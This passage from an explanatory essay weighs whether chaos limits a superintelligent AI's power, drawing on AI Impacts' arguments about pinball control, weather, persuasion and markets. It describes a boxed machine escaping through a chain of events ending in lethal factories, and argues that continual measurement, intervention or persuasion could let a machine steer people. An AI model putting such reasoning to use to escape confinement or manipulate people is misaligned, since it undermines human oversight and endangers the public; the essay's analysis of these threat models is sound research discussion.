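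They also pointed out that a player who can act during the bounces can overcome the chaos. Suppose a camera locates the ball at each bounce to a hundredth of a millimetre, and a magnet under the table can shift its path by up to a millimetre before the next. An error too small for the camera to detect grows to about a twentieth of a millimetre by the next bounce, which the camera can detect and the magnet can correct. The ball could then continue far beyond the twelfth bounce. By the data-rate theorem, controlling an error that grows fivefold per bounce takes only a little more than 2.3 bits of measurement per bounce. The magnet changes the rules of Heninger's game, but an agent in the world can use any equipment it can get.

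Chaos rules out some plans, although the critics are right that a limit on prediction does not imply an equal limit on skill. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which a machine confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain from a single remark, because it would have no chance to correct errors along the way. A machine that could watch events and keep intervening, or persuade people to pursue a goal and deal with problems as they arose, would not need to predict the whole chain.

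The two sides are closer than the word "ceiling" suggests. AI Impacts accepts that people could partly control the weather if they adjusted their actions every day, and that a machine could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. The tent map and weather experiments are consistent with the critics' claim that speed, foresight and strength can partly replace one another. Intelligence can help an agent use its instruments and equipment well or get better ones, but it can't make up for having no measurements or no way to act on them in time. Neither side has shown how many important tasks allow enough measurement and correction.

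Persuasion is one such task. AI Impacts argues that if brain activity is chaotic, even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original within about a second. A machine then could not choose its words by testing them on an exact simulation of the listener. But people can persuade one another without one, by watching how the listener reacts and changing their approach. Heninger and Johnson also say it is still unclear whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. Chaos may therefore make precise, long-term control of a person harder, but we can't infer from it how persuasive a machine could become.

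An agent trying to steer a market must deal with other agents who respond to what it does, as well as with any chaos. AI Impacts notes that traders look for patterns in market prices and act on them, which tends to make the patterns disappear. Chaos limits everyone's forecasts, but an agent that measures and reacts faster than its rivals still has an advantage. AI Impacts itself doubts that people aided by more limited AI could compete effectively with a superintelligent machine.
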